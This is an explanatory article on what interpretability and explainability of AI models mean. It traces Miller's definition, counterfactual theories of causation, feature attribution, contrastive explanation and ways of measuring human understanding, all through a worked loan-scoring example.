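# Interpretability and explainability of AI models: what the terms mean and what depends on them

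## The definition, its origin and the words it uses

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrives at its outputs. Statisticians were concerned with this before it had a name. They have fitted linear regression models since the early nineteenth century and drawn conclusions about the world from their coefficients, whereas the more complex models of machine learning often predict well but are hard to interpret. Christoph Molnar, in the *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, dates the sudden growth of the field, also called explainable AI or XAI, to about 2015. Since then, authors have often defined interpretability with the same phrase, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". The authorship of this definition is uncertain, and most of its words need further definition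 before anyone can apply them to an actual model.

### Models, parameters and black boxes

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. A person can write one by hand, but usually a computer fits it to examples that come with the right answers. The computer adjusts numbers inside the function, called parameters, until the outputs come close to those answers.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

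score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

The formula counts income in units of €10,000, and the lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the lender refuses the loan. The formula is a linear model because it multiplies each input by a fixed number, called its weight (2 for income and −3 for missed payments), and adds up the results.

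A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The lender's rule can also be written as a tree. It first splits applicants by the number of payments they have missed, then approves those with no missed payments from an income of €25,000, those with one from €40,000, those with two from €55,000, and so on. Linear models and decision trees are the standard examples of models that people can follow. *Interpretability in ML*, a survey on the Alignment Forum, gives the usual reason, which is that the computation is simple and a linear model's parameters relate directly to how much each input matters. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) similarly describes interpreting a regression model by comparing its weights. This comparison needs care because the size of a weight depends on the units of its input. If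 the lender had recorded income in euros, the weight of 2 would have been 0.0002, but every decision would have been the same.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a non-linear function to it, and passes the result to the next layer. No step is much harder than the lender's sum, but there are a great many steps, and the numbers in the middle layers do not have names like "income".

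A black box is a model whose workings are either secret or too complex for a person to follow. If the lender keeps its formula secret, the formula is a black box to the applicant, even though a schoolchild could compute it. A large neural network may be a black box even to its makers, who can see every parameter.

Two pairs of terms classify the ways of dealing with this. A local account explains one decision (why was this applicant refused?), and a global account explains the model's behaviour as a whole (how does it treat missed payments in general?). The second pair separates models that are understandable from the start from those that are explained afterwards. In the terms of *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), a developer can make the model inherently interpretable, for instance by using a linear model over a few well-understood inputs, or can keep an inscrutable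 model and map it onto a simpler one that serves as its explanation. The latter is called a post-hoc explanation. The pairs overlap. University of York's *Interpretability techniques* classes every inherently interpretable technique as global as well. The lender's formula fits both terms because anyone who can follow it can work out any decision it yields.

### Why anyone wanted a definition

For a long time, people judged models mainly by their accuracy. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) connects the new interest in other criteria, such as safety and nondiscrimination, with the spread of machine learning into complex applications. Its examples of machine learning's reach include cars and predictive policing. Accuracy can also mislead. Molnar's *Introduction* describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background,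 a flaw that did not lower its performance on the test data. People affected by a model's decisions also want reasons for them. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) gives the example of a loan applicant rejected by a bank's model, who will most likely want to know why.

None of these demands is precise. A lender who promises regulators an "interpretable" model has promised nothing definite until someone defines the word, and a researcher's claim that one model is more interpretable than another is equally indefinite without a definition.

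### Who wrote the sentence

The definition comes from Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long survey of what AI researchers can learn about explanation from philosophy and psychology. The survey, which a journal published in 2019, draws on more than 200 papers from the social sciences. The definition takes up one line of a short subsection, 2.1.5, and Miller credits it to Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, a workshop survey.

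That credit is doubtful, at least for the wording. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, quotes Biran and Cotton as considering systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", and adds that Miller adapted their definition. If so, Miller changed it considerably. The version Rogha quotes is a condition on a system's operations that is either met or not, whereas Miller's is a matter of degree and concerns the cause of a decision. A programmer may understand how the lender's software multiplies and subtracts without having looked at what caused a particular refusal.

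The familiar wording is probably Miller's, as the dates also suggest. Miller's first version is dated 23 June 2017 and does not cite Biran and Cotton. Their paper is from a workshop at the 26th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which met in Melbourne from 19 to 25 August 2017. Miller could easily have come across it, because Miller, Howe and Sonenberg wrote *Explainable AI* (2017) for the same workshop. The credit to Biran and Cotton appears in Miller's revised version of August 2018. Yet Honegger's master's thesis, dated 15 August 2018, already quotes the sentence and attributes it to Miller alone, as one would expect if Honegger had read the earlier version. This is not proof, and Biran and Cotton may have put the idea in more than one way.

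Later writers differ on whom they credit. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) cites both works for Miller's sentence. Molnar's chapter *Interpretability* credits only Miller and changes "an observer" to "a human". Molnar's textbook accounts for much of the phrase's circulation. It is now in its third edition, which Leanpub's *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists as last updated in March 2025. O'Reilly's *Model Explainability and Interpretability*, a chapter in another textbook, changes the observer to "human beings" but still presents the words as a direct quotation from Miller.

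Replacing "an observer" with "a human" changes the definition slightly. It excludes machine observers, which some definitions allow, and wrongly suggests that any human will do.

### Explanation and justification

In the same subsection, Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing, which many authors do not, but distinguishes both from explanation. An explanation is one way for an observer to come to understand a decision. The main alternative, according to Miller's introduction, is for a system to take into account, while it computes its decision, how well a person could understand the result. The lender's formula is interpretable in this way to anyone who has it and can do the arithmetic, even without an explanation. *Interpretability* also uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and reserves "explanation" for accounts of individual predictions.

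For Miller, a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it. Suppose a loan officer tells the refused applicant that people with debts as large as theirs often fail to repay. This may be true and may make the refusal sensible, but it cannot have produced the refusal, because the formula does not use debt. If the officer says instead that two missed payments took six points off a score of eight, the applicant has an explanation but can still ask whether three points per missed payment is fair.

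*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with the giving of reasons in law, distinguishes the terms differently. An explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification adds why the decision is right and just, so the explanation is part of the justification. By that standard, the officer's remark about debt is neither. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017) uses "justification" in another sense, in which what needs justifying is the human decision maker's trust in a prediction. Miller's usage is the most convenient for judging models because it allows for a good reason that had no influence on the outcome, and people who defend a decision after the fact are rather likely to give such reasons.

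### Degree, observer, understand, cause, decision

The definition describes interpretability as a degree but gives no scale for measuring it. *Interpretability* acknowledges that a mathematical definition is difficult and instead calls one model more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier for a human to comprehend. This would rank models if people agreed about what is easier, but it would not give them numerical scores.

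*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) proposes a numerical measure of understanding that compares only the outputs of two systems, A and B. A understands B on a given input if their outputs differ by no more than a small tolerance, δ. The degree to which A understands B, u, is the proportion of inputs on which this holds. Suppose B is the lender's formula and A is a loan officer who believes that each missed payment lowers the score by two points, when it lowers it by three. Of ten applicants, six have missed no payments, three have missed one and one has missed two. The officer's scores are therefore exact for six applicants, one point off for three and two points off for one. For the same officer and model, the degree of understanding is 0.9 with a tolerance of 1.5 points and 0.6 with a tolerance of 0.5.

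A more serious problem is that matching outputs are weak evidence that someone has understood a cause. An officer who had memorised the ten scores from a printed list would reach a perfect 1. The paper partly addresses this with a second definition, for systems whose intermediate results are visible, that covers the sequence of steps as well as the final output. Even so, the number measures agreement between two computations, which may or may not amount to understanding.

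The choice of observer matters at least as much. Honegger points out that one person may be comfortable inverting matrices and another reading candlestick charts (the price charts that traders use), so what is interpretable to the first may not be to the second. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), something counts as an explanation only for a target group whose members can process it, so a navigation system that explains its route by voice alone has explained nothing to a deaf driver. Time matters too, since something complicated may be explainable to a person with an afternoon to spare but not to the same person in a hurry. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also bases its terms on the audience, using "explainability" for explanation directed at ordinary people and "interpretability", in a narrow sense, for explanation directed at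 theorists.

Interpretability, as Miller defines it, is therefore a relation between a model and a person, so the claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. The lender's formula is interpretable to its author and perhaps to most applicants who see it, but not to an applicant who gets only a letter of refusal.

An observer's feeling of having understood is not enough to show that they have, as *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* notes when it distinguishes this feeling from genuine understanding. Some authors therefore prefer a test that other people can check, which is whether a person can consistently predict the model's output.

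The word "cause" is hard to apply even when every number is known. The refused applicant scored 2 and needed 5. One fewer missed payment or another €15,000 of income would have raised the score to exactly 5, and a lender with a threshold of 2 would have approved the application as it stood. The missed payments, the income and the threshold could each be called the cause, and the choice among them depends on one's theory of causation and on the outcome the applicant had expected instead. One could also ask why a missed payment lowers the score by three points, and the answer to that lies in the lender's data or policy, outside the formula.

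Miller uses "decision" for any output of an AI system, whether an action or a category assigned to an image. Miller focuses mainly on "everyday explanation", which covers why a particular thing happened, and only secondarily on general relationships. So the definition, as worded, is local, because it refers to the cause of *a* decision. Yet people use it to grade whole models, as *Interpretability* does when it compares models by how easily people comprehend their decisions. This causes no problem for the lender, because a single formula accounts for every case. With a neural network, a person might have a good explanation of one refusal but no idea what the network will do with the next applicant. The definition doesn't specify how many decisions, or which ones, a person must understand before the model counts as interpretable.

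## What counts as the cause of a model's decision

Work on explainable AI mostly relies on counterfactual theories of causation, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The refused applicant earned €40,000, had missed two payments and scored 2 where the lender required 5. Under such a theory, the refusal had several causes, and which of them a person chooses depends on what they compare the refusal with.

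### What would have happened otherwise

David Hume defined a cause in counterfactual terms in 1748 but never developed the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), it became popular only after David Lewis published a full theory in 1973. Lewis held that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would not have happened without C. To judge this, he considers the imaginary situations without C that otherwise differ least from reality. The two events must also be distinct. If a person had not said "Hello", they would not have said "Hello" loudly, but saying it did not cause saying it loudly, because there was only one greeting.

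Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned the idea into a procedure that suits computer models. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that determine some variables from others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one sets its value directly, leaves the equations for the other variables alone and recomputes. In the lender's case the variables are income, missed payments, score and decision, and the equations are the formula and the threshold of 5.

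Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives three conditions for an actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. If the cause had taken some other value, the effect would not have happened. During this test one may hold other variables at the values they really had.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it meets the first two conditions alone.

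When nobody needs to hold anything fixed, the second condition is the "but-for" test that lawyers use: but for the cause, no effect.

The applicant had that income and payment record, and the lender refused, so the first condition holds. With one fewer missed payment, or an income of 5.5 (€55,000), the score would have reached 5 and the lender would have approved the application. The missed payments and the income are therefore each a cause of the refusal. The third condition rules out counting the two together as a further cause, because changing either one is enough to change the decision. It also excludes irrelevant additions. Halpern points out that without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

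The second condition requires only *some* other value, so it is rather easy to meet. The lender would approve anyone with a high enough income, so income is a cause of every refusal it makes. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) sharpens the definition so that one value *rather than another* causes one outcome rather than another. Under this version, an income of 4 rather than 5.5 caused the refusal, but an income of 4 rather than 5 did not, because 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 4 is still too low.

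### Cause and contribution

Many tools that explain models instead produce a feature attribution, which is a list of how much each input contributed to an output. These contributions have to be measured against some other case. Suppose the lender's typical applicant has an income of 5 and no missed payments, and so scores 10. The refused applicant scored eight points less. Income accounts for 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 of the difference and missed payments for −3 × (2 − 0) = −6.

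These numbers divide up the score, but the lender's decision is a yes or a no. If the applicant's income rises to the typical 5 and nothing else changes, the score is 4 and the lender still refuses. If the applicant has no missed payments and the income stays at 4, the score is 8 and the lender approves. So in this comparison the missed payments made the difference between refusal and approval and the income did not, even though the income has an attribution of −2.

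A different comparison gives a different list, which is also arithmetically correct. A better-paid applicant who has an income of 8 and has also missed two payments scores 10 too, but now all eight points of the difference come from income and none from the missed payments.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) ask in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, "the contribution compared to what?" With text, the natural comparison is to set a word's count to zero. With a loan model that accepts only valid salaries, the analyst has to compare the applicant's salary with another valid one, and it is unclear which. The choice is harder still with images. Comparing an image with a uniformly grey one makes grey pixels seem to have no effect, while comparing it with a blurred copy makes the model seem to rely on fine texture and ignore colour.

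An attribution also gives each input a single number, although an input's effect may depend on how much it changes. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller, in which someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has three wings would not change this belief, since a bee can lose a wing, but if it has two, it may well be a fly. Similarly, another €10,000 of income would not change the lender's decision, but another €15,000 would reverse it.

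### Two conditions that are each enough

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a rule that refuses anyone who has missed two or more payments or whose income is below €30,000. An applicant who earns €25,000 and has missed two payments meets both conditions. The lender would still refuse if only one condition were met, so the test implies that neither caused the refusal.

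*Causes and Explanations*, the paper that set out the Halpern–Pearl approach, uses a case of two fires to show that effects do not always depend counterfactually on their causes. Lewis had left such cases out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people have no clear judgements about them, so the cases cannot be used to test a theory.

The versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition differ here. The earlier ones let the investigator change other facts as well, within limits. If the applicant's income is set to 4, the missed payments become decisive, so they count as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the income. The 2015 version only lets the investigator hold other facts at their real values, so the income cannot be set to 4 when testing the missed payments. Only a change to both conditions reverses the refusal, so the pair is the cause and each condition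 is part of it. Halpern reaches the same result for a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started, and concedes that there is no convincing way to show that one definition is the right one. For the applicant, the 2015 verdict is more useful because it shows that clearing the missed payments alone will not help.

Attribution methods disagree about this applicant too. Relative to someone who meets neither condition, a method that only changes one feature of the actual case at a time gives both features zero. A method that averages over every combination of the other features gives each one half. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe methods of both kinds and say that none is better than the others a priori. A measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern, which Miller recommends to AI researchers, also gives each feature one half. It equals 1/(N + 1), where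 N is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Under the original formula, N is 0 for both income and missed payments, so each is fully responsible, whatever their attributions.

What counts as the cause can also depend on how the software works. Suppose the program checks missed payments first and stops as soon as an applicant fails a check. This has the same structure as a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is the cause, although the bottle would have broken anyway. Halpern gets this result by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle, and one can likewise add variables for whether the applicant failed each check. The applicant never failed the income check, because the program stopped before reaching it. If one holds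 that fact fixed and removes the missed payments, no ground for refusal remains, so the missed payments are the cause and the income is not part of it.

Yet this program refuses exactly the same people as one that always runs both checks. Two models can give the same output for every input and still differ in what caused a decision. Trying out inputs cannot reveal the difference, so researchers have to look inside the model, as they do when they intervene on the internal parts of neural networks. The difference may not matter to an applicant who only wants a loan. Halpern thinks that adding variables for a mechanism indicates an interest in that mechanism, and such an applicant may have none.

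### Why this rather than that

Even a correct list of causes may not answer the question a person asked. A main finding of Miller's survey of the social sciences is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". The foil is a different outcome, so it differs from the counterfactuals used to test for causes, which suppose that the cause was absent.

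Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour?" If the neighbour has the same income and no missed payments, the answer is the missed payments. If the neighbour also missed two payments but has an income of 6, and so scored 6, the answer is the income. Lipton's rule is that a good answer cites a cause of the fact (the refusal) that has no counterpart in the history of the foil (the neighbour's approval). The answer therefore leaves out anything the two cases share, however important it is to the score.

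Miller's example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features. In its table, spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, while beetles have six legs, two compound eyes and two wings. Flies differ from beetles only in having five eyes. When a user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, the explanation is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asked why another picture shows a fly instead of a beetle, the explanation would have to be the number of eyes, because both animals have six legs.

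The contrast does not always leave only one cause. Spiders and beetles differ in four of the five features in the table, and the program mentions only legs. Miller's second finding is that people also select one or two causes from a great many, and do so in a biased way. In experiments that Miller reports, Kahneman and Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones who died in a car accident on the way home, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Mr Jones had taken an unusual route in one version and left work early in the other. Participants tended to undo the unusual event in their version. When asked to imagine being relatives of the teenager who drove the other vehicle, they more often undid something the teenager had done. A diagram of the causes in this short story contains over 20 events and 30 causes.

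The same preference explains why people say faulty seals caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode and do not mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is present at every launch. The lender's threshold is similar to the oxygen because it applies to every applicant. If most applicants have an ordinary income and a clean record, people will probably name the missed payments as the cause, although the income passes the same causal test. However, these experiments were about accidents and human actions, and Miller proposed extending their findings to the outputs of models.

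Miller concludes that causal attribution, in the sense of identifying causes rather than giving features numerical weights, is not causal explanation. A program that extracts and displays a chain of causes has not explained anything, because most lay users could not interpret the chain. An explanation also has to fit what the listener already knows, so Halpern's formal definition requires it to guarantee the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible. A clerk who knows the formula but nothing about the applicant needs both the income of 4 and the two missed payments, because the applicant would have been approved with that income and a clean record, or with those missed payments and a high enough income. A clerk who already knows the income needs only the missed payments. Both figures are causes of the refusal in either case, but the explanation depends on what the clerk already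 knows.

One practical response is to give people an alternative case in place of a list. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a method by Wachter and others that looks for an input *c* close to the actual input *x* for which the model *f* would have produced a desired output *T*. It does so by making this quantity small:

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

The first term penalises missing the target, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and *d* measures the distance between the two inputs. If the target is a score of 5, one fewer missed payment and an income of 5.5 both reach it exactly, so the choice between them depends on the distance. If €10,000 and one missed payment each count as one unit, the payment is the smaller change, at 1 against 1.5. If a missed payment counts as two units, perhaps because nobody can undo one, the method selects the higher income. Although the calculation is exact, the cause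 given to the applicant depends on how someone chose to define the distance.

Mittelstadt and colleagues report that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanation is contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that people sometimes ask a plain question out of curiosity, with no contrast in mind, and then want an unbroken causal story. The applicant's question is contrastive, since people who ask why a lender refused them nearly always had an approval in mind.

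### Inputs, weights, data and goals

Nearly all the candidate causes so far have been facts about the applicant, but the same tests apply to the model. If the weight on missed payments had been −1.5 instead of −3, the score would have been 8 − 3 = 5 and the lender would have approved. With a weight of −2, the score would have been 4 and the lender would still have refused. The fact that the weight was −3 rather than −1.5 is therefore a cause of the decision in the same sense as the missed payments are.

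If a computer learned that weight from past borrowers, the training data are a cause as well. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) describes the direct test, in which researchers remove an example from the training data, retrain the model and check how its output changes. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the change with approximations called influence functions instead. With thousands of borrowers in the data, removing one will seldom reverse a refusal, so the cause in the training data will usually be a large group of examples.

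A decision can also be traced further back, to the designers' choices. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh 2021) follows a job applicant, Nora, whom an algorithm has rejected. Her features can explain the rejection, but so can the decision to represent her through those features, the training data, or the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. The company also had to decide what the algorithm should predict. An earlier version of the argument, *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh 2019), supposes that staff turnover is costly, so the company defines a good employee as one who stays a long time. With another definition, Nora might have got the job. Kasirzadeh also cites a study of systems for allocating health care that used patients' predicted costs to measure how much they would benefit, with harmful results for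 Black patients. A list of those patients' features would not have shown that the choice of target caused the harm.

Miller's imaginary dialogue with the arthropod program moves through similar levels. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the program refers to its training set. It is also asked why it did not consider an octopus, and it answers that its function is only to classify arthropods.

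Miller's definition of interpretability doesn't specify which kind of cause an observer has to understand. The applicant may understand that two missed payments lowered the score without knowing why each lowered it by three points. An engineer may know how training produced the weights but not have looked at the applicant's file. Each understands a cause that the other doesn't, so anyone who claims the model is interpretable should specify which kind of cause people can understand.

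### Causes of the output and causes in the world

All these tests are fairly easy to run on a model, because its owner can change an input, run the model again and see the result, which a historian or a doctor can seldom do. But the results are about the model's output, and people readily mistake them for facts about the world.

A feature can raise or lower a model's output without affecting the outcome the model predicts. Missed payments lower the score, but they may not make a person less able to repay a loan, since losing a job could cause both. If a relative paid the applicant's overdue bills, the score might rise while the risk of default stayed the same. Similarly, in a well-known medical case, a model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma because those patients had received more intensive care.

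The opposite mistake is to conclude that something had no influence because the model does not use it. Moraffah and colleagues give the example of asking whether a protected feature such as race or gender caused a system to reject an applicant. The lender's formula does not contain gender, so a test on the model will show no effect. But if women in the area earn less than men for the same work, an applicant's gender may have lowered her income and so led to the refusal. Changing one input to the model also leaves the others as they were, while a change in the applicant's life could alter several. An applicant who had earned €55,000 for the past few years might never have missed a payment, and would then have scored 11 instead of 5.

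### Explanations that cite no cause

Some philosophers deny that every explanation is causal. Kasirzadeh's simplest example is a mother who cannot share 23 strawberries equally among her three children. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3, which is a fact of arithmetic, not an event that caused her failure. Another is the puzzle of Königsberg, where nobody could find a walk that crossed each of the town's seven bridges exactly once. Euler proved that such a walk exists only if every part of the town has an even number of bridges or exactly two parts have an odd number, and Königsberg met neither condition.

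Miller acknowledges non-causal explanation but does not cover it, and Kasirzadeh objects that this omits something essential to machine learning. Training is mathematical optimisation, and its result depends on mathematical facts. When a program draws up a hospital's nursing rota by linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, part of the reason for the rota is that the technique arrives at that solution. Kasirzadeh argues that the mathematics of the algorithm that assessed Nora is likewise part of the reason for her rejection.

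Some of the loan model's behavior has an explanation of this kind too. The lender never approves anyone with two missed payments and an income below €55,000, because 2 × income − 6 reaches 5 only when income reaches 5.5. The counterfactual test doesn't work on this arithmetic, because in Lewis's theory any statement about what would follow from an impossibility is automatically true. "If 8 − 6 were not 2, the lender would have approved" is therefore true, and so is the same sentence with "refused".

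The best reply starts from Kasirzadeh's own statement that a different loss function could have produced a different output. This is an ordinary counterfactual about a choice the designers made, and the same holds for the algorithm and the features. Much of what she classes as mathematical explanation is therefore causal explanation at the level of design. The mathematics connects the design choice to the output, as the lender's formula connects missed payments to a score, and it need not be a competing cause.

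This reply is incomplete, because a person may know all the choices and still not see why they lead to the result. In the standard theory, mathematical facts hold in every situation that anyone considers possible, so everyone already knows them and they cannot explain anything. Halpern's *Mathematical Explanations* adds impossible situations to those that a person who has not worked out the mathematics considers possible. The fact that 4373 equals 62² + 23² can then explain why it is the sum of two squares. For someone who knows Fermat's theorem on such sums, a better explanation is arguably that 4373 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Halpern's approach extends the formal theory of causation to mathematics, though a critic could say that it merely stretches the word "cause".

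The examples may not all be of one kind, as Ross and Woodward (2023) also note in *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. The people of Königsberg could have made the walk possible by building another bridge, but nobody can make 23 divisible by 3. The causal definition seems adequate for a single decision such as the refusal, because some input, weight or design choice could always have been different. It fits less well when someone asks what a model can never do, because the answer is a proof, which a person could follow without learning the cause of any particular decision.

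## What it takes for a person to understand, and how to measure it

Miller's definition requires an observer to understand the cause of a decision. Researchers can't see that understanding directly, even when everyone agrees on the cause, so they usually test whether a person can predict what the model will do. Successful prediction is useful evidence of understanding, but a person can have either one without the other. People who predict a model well can also be poor at noticing its mistakes.

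### Prediction as a test

Molnar's *Interpretability* gives a second definition alongside Miller's: "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". The wording is Molnar's, but the idea comes from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently" predict its results. This earlier definition sets a condition rather than a degree, and it requires speed as well as accuracy.

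They applied it to a program that summarises a large collection of images by selecting typical examples (prototypes) and unusual ones (criticisms). In a pilot study, four people assigned new pictures of animals to groups such as red foxes and kit foxes. They got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 56% with 100 images of each kind. But they were fastest with prototypes alone, at 1.04 minutes per question against 1.37 with criticisms added. Because people were more accurate but slower with criticisms, the definition does not determine which summary was more interpretable. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a reading group, noted the small number of participants.

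Memory can produce correct predictions too. Suppose the lender rounds incomes to whole units of €10,000, treats anything above 20 units as 20, and stops counting missed payments at 12. That leaves 21 × 13 = 273 kinds of applicant, and an officer with a good memory could learn all 273 decisions without seeing the formula. The officer would pass any prediction test, and could even say what would have happened if the refused applicant had missed one payment instead of two, by recalling a different entry. But the memorized decisions would not show what would happen if the lender raised its threshold from 5 to 6, because they include only approvals and refusals, not scores.

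The opposite case is a linear model with 500 inputs. The engineer who built it may know what every weight does and still be unable to add up 500 products in her head. She fails the prediction test without a computer and passes it with one, although she understands the model equally well both times.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton treats ease of calculation as a property of models, which he calls simulatability. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well 1,000 people could do such calculations with models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants either worked out a model's output from its input, or were given the output and worked out the new one after a small change to the input. They were less accurate when the task required more operations, so a prediction test partly measures patience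 and skill at arithmetic.

Memorisation is seldom a concern, because most models have far too many possible inputs for anyone to memorise the outputs. Someone who correctly predicts the outputs for unfamiliar cases has probably learned something general about the model. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, because it could come from a misunderstanding or an arithmetic error.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

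Many philosophers think understanding takes more than knowing a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. This person knows the cause but will keep asking questions until they see how the moon's pull makes the water rise and fall. By that standard, an applicant told only that missed payments caused the refusal does not yet understand it.

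Stephen Grimm argues that understanding can sometimes be passed on easily. If a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once, because they already know how traffic delays people. Most loan applicants know why lenders dislike missed payments, so the answer "missed payments" may be enough for them. Such a short answer would not be enough if the cause were unfamiliar, such as the time of day they filled in the form.

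Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it, and that a person can know an explanation without grasping it. He imagines a biology student who memorises the formulas for "effective population", an adjusted figure that makes simple models of animal populations more accurate. The student answers the exam questions correctly but does not know why the real population size needs adjusting. Strevens proposes that grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it. On this view, one could test whether a loan officer grasps what a missed payment is by checking whether they can recognise one in real payment records, for instance when a customer's bank has returned a transfer.

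Other philosophers look for the ability to answer what-if questions. A mechanic who understands engines can anticipate how changing one part will affect the others, even in an engine they have never seen. The evidence that someone understands a model would be correct answers about what happens when its inputs, weights or thresholds change, a test that the officer who memorised the list would fail. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, adds a criterion from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, that a person can anticipate consequences qualitatively, without calculating them. The engineer with 500 inputs meets it because she knows that in a linear model the same change to an input always has the same effect, so one more missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same amount.

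Wilkenfeld proposes in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step, whereas a logician remembers the main points and reconstructs the rest. Similarly, the officer with the list has to remember 273 decisions, while someone who knows the formula can work them all out from two weights and a threshold. A researcher could test for this kind of understanding by giving people a short summary of a model and checking how much of its behaviour they can reconstruct.

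Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan argue that none of these abilities is special to understanding, since ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. Their objection makes little difference to measurement, because researchers would test for the same abilities whether they called them understanding or knowledge.

### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Unlike Miller's definition, theirs does not mention causes or decisions. They also leave "understandable" undefined and propose to settle its meaning by experiment. They distinguish three levels of evaluation.

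In application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use a system carry out their real task with it. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. The lender could give its loan officers real applications, show the formula to half of them, and count how many mistaken refusals each group catches. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing any improvement with the improvement from explanations written by people.

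Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, often with lay people. Researchers could show volunteers the lender's formula and an applicant with an income of 4 and two missed payments, then ask what the model will decide. Or they could also show the refusal and ask what would have to change for the lender to approve. They can also show people two explanations and ask which is better, though this measures preference more than understanding.

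Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property of the model, such as its size, as a proxy for interpretability, and involves no people. Choosing the property is difficult. By size, the lender's formula is simpler than the equivalent decision tree, because it contains only three numbers, including the threshold, while the tree needs a separate income threshold for each number of missed payments. But for an applicant with a clean record, the tree takes only two comparisons, while the formula takes two multiplications, a subtraction and a comparison. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but the experiments may not all favour the same measure. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes a method that uses people's performance to choose among models, and its results favoured different proxies on different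 datasets.

Some researchers now use a second model in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one to predict the outputs of the model under study. The more the explanations improve its accuracy, the more useful they are supposed to be to people. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. If the second model can answer a question by itself, it may predict the studied model's answer without using the explanation.

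### Clear models and black boxes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They argue that researchers cannot manipulate or measure interpretability directly and can only vary factors that may influence it, such as the number of inputs, and measure what people then do.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear regression model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights (a "clear" model) and half saw only its prediction (a black box). These were the four main conditions, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same rounded predictions for ordinary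 apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practicing on ten apartments, they went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

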